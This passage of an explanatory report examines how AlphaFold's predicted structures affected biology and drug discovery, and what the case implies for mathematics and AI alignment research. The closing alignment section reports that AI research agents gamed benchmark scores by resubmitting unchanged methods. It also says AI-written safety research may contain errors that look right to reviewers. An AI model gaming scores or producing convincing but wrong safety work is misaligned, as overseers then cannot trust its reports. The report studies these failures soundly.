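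Hill and Stein use Tmem81 as an example of a newly available structure prompting research, but it fits that description only loosely. The researchers who found Tmem81's partners ran AlphaFold-Multimer thousands of times, with ColabFold, on their own computers. The database's prediction of Tmem81 alone would not have revealed those partners. The discovery is therefore better evidence of the value of open software than of the database.

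### No visible shift in early drug research

Drug discovery usually begins by testing small molecules against a protein to see which ones bind it or change its activity. The public database ChEMBL collects the results from papers and patents. It holds more than 24 million measurements, each for one compound and one target. The serotonin transporter, which many antidepressants act on, accounts for 16,113 of them, from 963 experiments.

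Hill and Stein repeated their comparison using these measurements instead of papers. Tests on unsolved proteins rose by an estimated 2% relative to tests on solved ones, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. The interval includes zero, but it also includes the whole range of 16% to 25% that they found for basic research, so the data can't show that drug research responded any less.

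The estimate is imprecise because testing is concentrated on very few proteins. From 2017 to 2020, only 0.4% of unsolved proteins had any test in ChEMBL, compared with 7.6% of solved ones. One large screen of a single protein can noticeably change the unsolved group's total. About 40% of the measurements also had no usable date.

ChEMBL also lacks much of the most relevant research. Drug companies do a large part of this testing and often never publish it. Published results appear with a delay, and the data stop in 2024, three years after the first predictions became available. If a company began testing compounds in 2022 on a protein with a newly predicted structure, its results could easily be missing.

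If the lack of a shift is real, one explanation is that structural biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins worth targeting. Hill and Stein doubt this. They cite a US government programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. The estimate shows that many possible targets remain unused, but it does not show how many lacked a structure in 2021.

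They find it more likely that a structure is not enough to start a drug project. Before a company tests thousands of compounds, it needs evidence that changing the protein's activity would affect a disease. For HIV-1 protease, researchers first showed that viruses with a disabled enzyme could not infect cells, which gave structural biologists a reason to solve the enzyme's structure. Most unsolved proteins lack such evidence. Producing it takes years of experiments in cells and animals. The recent growth in disease papers on unsolved proteins could mean this work has begun.

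Soon after the 2021 release, the Chemistry World column *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* argued more broadly that even when a drug project has a good target, the target's structure is "very, very rare[ly]" what holds up the work. Chemists judge compounds by testing them on the protein or on living cells, and a structure at most suggests which compound to make next. About 85% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, because the target was wrong or the drug had unforeseen effects. On this view, AlphaFold's largest contribution to medicine could be indirect, through basic research that helps companies choose better targets.

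### Docking compounds into predicted pockets

Drug developers might also avoid predicted structures because their pockets are not accurate enough. Researchers can test this with docking, in which a program places a molecule in a protein's pocket in many positions, scores how well it fits in each, and repeats this for millions of molecules. Chemists then make or buy some of the best-scoring molecules and measure what share of them bind, which is called the hit rate.

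Researchers have mostly tested docking on molecules already known to bind. *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?* (2023) tested it on G-protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), membrane proteins that form the largest class of drug targets. The binding pockets in AlphaFold2's models were nearly as close to an experimental structure as two experimental structures with different drugs bound are to each other. Yet docking placed molecules much less accurately in the models than in experimental structures, even those determined without the molecules being docked. The AlphaFold2 models gave no better results than older models based on related proteins. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*, reports docking success rates on another test set of about 20% for AlphaFold2 models and 40%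 for crystal structures.

These tests may favour the experimental structures. A pocket often adjusts to the molecule bound in it, so a structure measured with one drug tends to suit similar drugs. Chemists may also have found some of the known molecules by using that structure. A fairer test is to search for new molecules using both predicted and experimental structures, then compare the number of hits from each.

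In *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery* (2024), Lyu, Kapolka and colleagues compared docking against predicted and experimental structures for two receptors whose predictions came out first. For the sigma-2 receptor, they docked the same 490 million molecules into each structure. Of 119 molecules chosen with the prediction, 64 bound (54%), compared with 70 of 138 (51%) chosen with the crystal structure. With samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of the crystal structure to 15 in favour of the prediction. For the serotonin receptor 5-HT2A, they docked 1.6 billion molecules, and the rates were 26% with the prediction and 23% with the experimental structure.

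The predicted sigma-2 structure had done badly on the older kind of test. When Lyu and colleagues docked the 138 molecules from the crystal-structure search into its pocket, none ranked in the top 300,000. The two searches had no hits in common, and only one of the 134 hits shared its chemical core with a hit from the other search. The predicted pocket was slightly smaller and suited different molecules. The crystal-structure search found six very tight binders and the search using the prediction found two, but the tightest from each were almost equally strong.

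Lyu and colleagues had chosen receptors whose predicted pockets were open, so their result applies to a favourable subset of predictions. Other predicted pockets had partly collapsed. In the receptor MRGPRX4, for example, 4 of a known molecule's 26 atoms would have collided with the protein.

Later searches for new molecules gave mixed results:

| Target | Hit rate with AlphaFold2 models | Comparison |
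|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 | 54% | 51% with a crystal structure |
| 5-HT2A | 26% | 23% with a cryo-EM structure |
| TAAR1, a possible target for antipsychotic drugs | 60% | Less than half as high with a model based on related proteins |
| CCR5, an immune receptor | 1 of 18 | None |
| CCR2, a close relative of CCR5 | 3 of 18 | None |

The TAAR1 result comes from *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* (2024). One of the most potent compounds from that search had antipsychotic-like effects in rodents. In 2026 another group searched with an experimental structure of TAAR1 and essentially the same docking program. Their paper, *Structure based discovery of antipsychotic-like TAAR1 agonists*, reports that the earlier AlphaFold2 search had a substantially better hit rate, but that compounds from the two searches bound about equally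 well. These were separate projects, so differences in how the teams chose molecules could explain some of the gap in hit rates.

The two immune receptors come from *Combining AlphaFold with Focused Virtual Library Design* (2025), which looked for molecules for a less usual site on the inner side of the membrane. The paper calls AlphaFold models useful but advises checking them first and adjusting residues where necessary. It tested only 18 compounds per receptor, too few to show whether the models or the difficult site caused the low rates.

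Published hit rates are probably too high. *The Last Mile Problem* (2026) notes that they often exceed 20%, but that researchers almost never publish failed searches. This bias affects comparisons between papers more than comparisons within one, so the sigma-2 and 5-HT2A results are the most informative in the table.

Researchers have recently tried to improve their chances of finding molecules that bind by modeling many versions of each pocket. *Discovery of Novel Chemotype LRRK2 Inhibitors Through AlphaFold2-Generated Structure-Based Docking Screen* (2026) produced 500 variants of one predicted structure, mainly by moving its side chains, and found new inhibitors of the enzyme LRRK2. *Improving AlphaFold2 Performance in Virtual Screens Targeting GPCRs* (2026) made sets of 1,000 models for each of ten receptors and compared them with 119 experimental structures. Newer programs such as AlphaFold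 3 instead predict the protein and the molecule together.

Researchers with many versions of a pocket need a way to choose among them. The TAAR1 team began with 100 AlphaFold2 models and kept those that best separated known TAAR1 binders from similar molecules assumed not to bind. This method works for proteins with known binders, but almost none of the proteins whose structures were unsolved in 2021 have any.

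## What the case can tell other fields that receive AI research output

AlphaFold predicted protein structures faster, more cheaply and in far greater numbers than people could determine them. Hill and Stein count about 130,000 different proteins whose structures laboratories had solved and published in half a century. Within about a year of opening, the AlphaFold Database held some 1,500 times as many predictions.

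A single prediction was usually less accurate than a good experiment, except for some small proteins in solution. Hill and Stein call AlphaFold2's accuracy "near-experimental", which is truer of the overall fold than of the fine detail.

Structural biologists could still determine structures more accurately by experiment than the AI could predict them, so they could treat its predictions as quick drafts to correct. A field would find it harder to spot the AI's mistakes if the AI's output were better than anything its experts could produce.

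### What made the predictions easy to absorb

Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, notes that the problem AlphaFold2 addressed was a bottleneck for the field, with a vast number of possible answers and enough data to train a model. These features help explain why the tool worked and why people wanted it. Six further conditions help explain how the field absorbed so many predictions without any detected general decline in the quality of its experimental structures.

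AlphaFold2 addressed a well-defined question. It takes a protein's sequence and returns coordinates, which anyone can compare with an experimental structure. Hill and Stein note that the task AlphaFold might automate is much clearer than the task a chatbot might. Structural biology was lucky to have such a question, which exists because a protein's sequence largely determines its fold. Other fields can't create a fact like that. Researchers can often make a vague question precise, but they may leave out what matters most. AlphaFold2 returned one shape with no drug or partner bound, and biologists often needed the protein's other shapes.

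CASP, a trusted blind test of structure prediction, had run for 26 years before AlphaFold2's success, so biologists did not have to rely on DeepMind's own tests. Other fields could set up a similar test with fairly few resources: organisers, a scoring rule and researchers willing to withhold new results for a few weeks. They would need to start early, because a contest takes years to earn trust.

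AlphaFold gave each residue in a prediction its own confidence score, so crystallographers could delete the doubtful residues and keep the rest. With a single score for the whole protein, they would have had to accept or reject the entire prediction. Other fields can ask developers for similarly detailed scores, but developers need a large store of known answers to train a model to produce them. The scores also don't reveal every problem, as the fold-switching proteins showed.

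Crystallographers already used rough models routinely in molecular replacement, so their laboratories had the software and skills to use a prediction that was off by an ångström or so. This was mostly luck, since crystallographers had developed the method decades earlier for other reasons. A field expecting AI output could still look for places where its researchers already start with a guess and correct it.

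Researchers could reject predictions that conflicted with measurements. Crystallographers did not have to decide in advance whether to trust AlphaFold2, because a bad enough model would not fit the diffraction data. This condition held partly because many proteins can be measured, and partly because the field required laboratories to deposit their data. It is probably the most important of the six, because CASP and the confidence scores both depend on measured structures.

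DeepMind chose to give free access to AlphaFold 2 but did not offer AlphaFold 3 on the same terms. The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 seem to have hampered outside checking more than everyday use. Journals and funders could make access a condition of publication or funding, though *Nature* did not insist on it for AlphaFold 3.

Since all six conditions were present for AlphaFold2, its history can't show which of them another field could do without.

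### Bottlenecks, and what happens if AI removes them

Even though structural biologists absorbed the predictions easily, their experimental output hardly changed. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a general explanation. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and combines their outputs into a rate of progress:

progress ∝ (average of output^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

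θ measures how well a gain in one task can make up for weakness in another. At θ = 1, total output is the ordinary average of the task outputs, so gains in one task can raise it without limit. At θ = −1, total output is the harmonic mean, in which the weakest tasks count most. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which θ was about −1 for the median field.

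Suppose AI makes some tasks so productive that they cost almost nothing, while the research budget stays the same. With θ = −1, Jones's equations reduce to:

largest possible multiple of progress = 1 / (share of today's spending on all other tasks)²

If the tasks had to stay in fixed proportions, the share would not be squared, and the whole gain would come from spending the saved money on other tasks. The square appears because doing much more of the cheap tasks partly makes up for doing less of the others. Jones's examples assume that a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs:

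| Tasks that become almost free | Spending on all other tasks | Largest multiple of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of current machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All current machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

If AlphaFold2 had eliminated tasks that made up 10% of the cost of determining structures, output could have risen by at most 23%. Jones gives AlphaFold as an example of a radical gain in a narrow task that does little by itself to speed up drug design.

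The last row of the table shows how much depends on people still doing the other tasks, and in some fields AI may do those too. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that software developers test their work on computers, so AI can go through the whole cycle from question to test thousands of times, whereas drug discovery needs physical tests. Jones draws a similar contrast between pure mathematics, where a superhuman AI could multiply progress enormously, and particle physics, where experiments would still limit it.

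Economists disagree about how soon AI could take over the remaining tasks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in the book chapter *AI in Science*, assume that human judgement will remain hard for AI to match for perhaps ten years. They contrast this with a forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. They warn that such forecasts may be biased because they help AI companies raise money. Their own ten-year figure is also an assumption rather than a finding. The AlphaFold2 case can't settle the matter, because AlphaFold2 wasn't designed to purify proteins or grow crystals. Richardson suggests that larger effects may require tools that handle several related tasks, along with automated laboratories.

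### Whether AI narrows the questions a field asks

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in what scientists study. They used a language model to search 41.3 million natural-science papers published since 1980 and found 310,957 that used AI. They then placed each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread.

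The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. Papers citing the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Topics with abundant data attracted a disproportionate amount of AI research. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI tends to automate established fields instead of opening new ones. Individual scientists still have good reason to use AI, since those who do publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't.

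The paper's abstract calls the 4.63% a reduction in the range of topics that science studies, which goes beyond the evidence. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could keep nearly all its breadth even if those papers cluster. Some of the clustering may also come from shared vocabulary, because two papers that describe neural networks will resemble each other even if their subjects differ. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They also found that the papers citing an AI paper were spread slightly more widely than those citing a non-AI paper.

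The evidence on AlphaFold only weakly supports the idea that AI narrows research. Structural biologists and other biologists both seem to have moved somewhat towards less-studied proteins. AlphaFold may differ from most AI tools because its database supplied information where there had been none, which Hill and Stein compare to a floodlight. Many of the methods in Hao and colleagues' sample analyse data that a field already has, so they are most useful where data are plentiful. The two kinds of tool could therefore affect a field differently.

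### Mathematics: certain answers, disputed value

Mathematics meets some of the conditions better than structural biology does. Software called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a proof that passes needs no confidence score. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Mathematicians also already have a use for the output, because they can build on a proved theorem without following its proof.

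By 2026 AI could solve major open problems in many branches of mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published that September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the discipline's highest honours. They object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks because they consider solving a problem "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

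They argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies now often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or properly credited earlier work. Supervisors also choose problems to develop their students' skills, and an AI solution doesn't serve that purpose.

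Structural biologists could have made a similar complaint, since AlphaFold2 predicts a fold without explaining how the chain reaches it. The missing explanation mattered less to them because most users wanted the coordinates for some other purpose, whereas for many mathematicians the explanation is the main result they want.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen argues that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already work with computer-assisted proofs and a classification of finite simple groups too long for any one person to absorb fully. Nguyen thinks a "village" of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way.

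Nguyen's employer has an interest in the outcome, but the historical point is sound. However, it doesn't address the medallists' worry about speed. If AI produces proofs faster than people can interpret them, understanding becomes the bottleneck in Jones's sense. AI might also help people interpret proofs, and the declaration accepts that it could speed up genuine understanding. A proof assistant can't resolve the disagreement, because both sides accept that AI can produce correct proofs but differ over what mathematics is for.

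### AI alignment: measurable failures and untestable judgements

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of it resembles structure prediction, because researchers can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and received scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark from the agents, much as crystallographers set aside some diffraction spots to calculate R-free.

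For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

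The agents also sometimes cheated, which has no parallel in AlphaFold2. Monitoring software found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. AlphaFold2 was not given the diffraction data that crystallographers used to test its predictions, so it could not have tailored a prediction to them.

AI models did worse at judging research that nobody had yet carried out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model chose correctly in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for a coin toss. Baig and colleagues had the experts discuss their disagreements and kept only judgements the experts were highly confident in, so experts probably agree less on ordinary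 proposals. Even perfect agreement would show only that a model shares the experts' preferences, not that the preferred projects would succeed.

Broader tests found a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that the same research communities later published. Reviewers who did not know which were which found that the AI proposals trailed the papers most in expected success. Models may be able to learn this kind of judgement. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* that eleven leading models barely beat chance at rating ideas for management research. Models trained on journals' past decisions did much better, though this method assumes that those decisions were good.

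Chen and colleagues' agents had less need for judgement about untested ideas because they could test one quickly and move on to another. Crystallographers do much the same when they cut a predicted structure in several ways and keep the version that fits the data. Such judgement matters more when tests are slow, expensive or impossible.

The hardest question in alignment is whether a highly capable AI would behave well when it had the chance to cause serious harm. Testing this directly may be too dangerous, because the test would give the AI that chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists, for example, abandoned the aether, a substance once thought to carry light. In alignment, though, an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company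 to deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect the remaining errors in AI-written research to be ones reviewers tend to miss, because training rewards work that looks right to people. Wrong side chains in AlphaFold2's predictions also tend to look right, but crystallographers can check them against a density map. A reviewer of a safety assessment may have nothing comparable to check it against.

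A large volume of research can add to the false confidence. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, that chance is at least 10%. AlphaFold2's predictions also share errors, such as long helices that are slightly too straight, but crystallographers could discover these errors from measurements that did not depend on the program.

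Alignment researchers could still create some of the missing conditions in advance. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research projects whose results were not in their training data. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them. These exercises could serve as a CASP for questions whose answers are known, but they can't establish whether a safety assessment is right about a system more capable than any yet tested.
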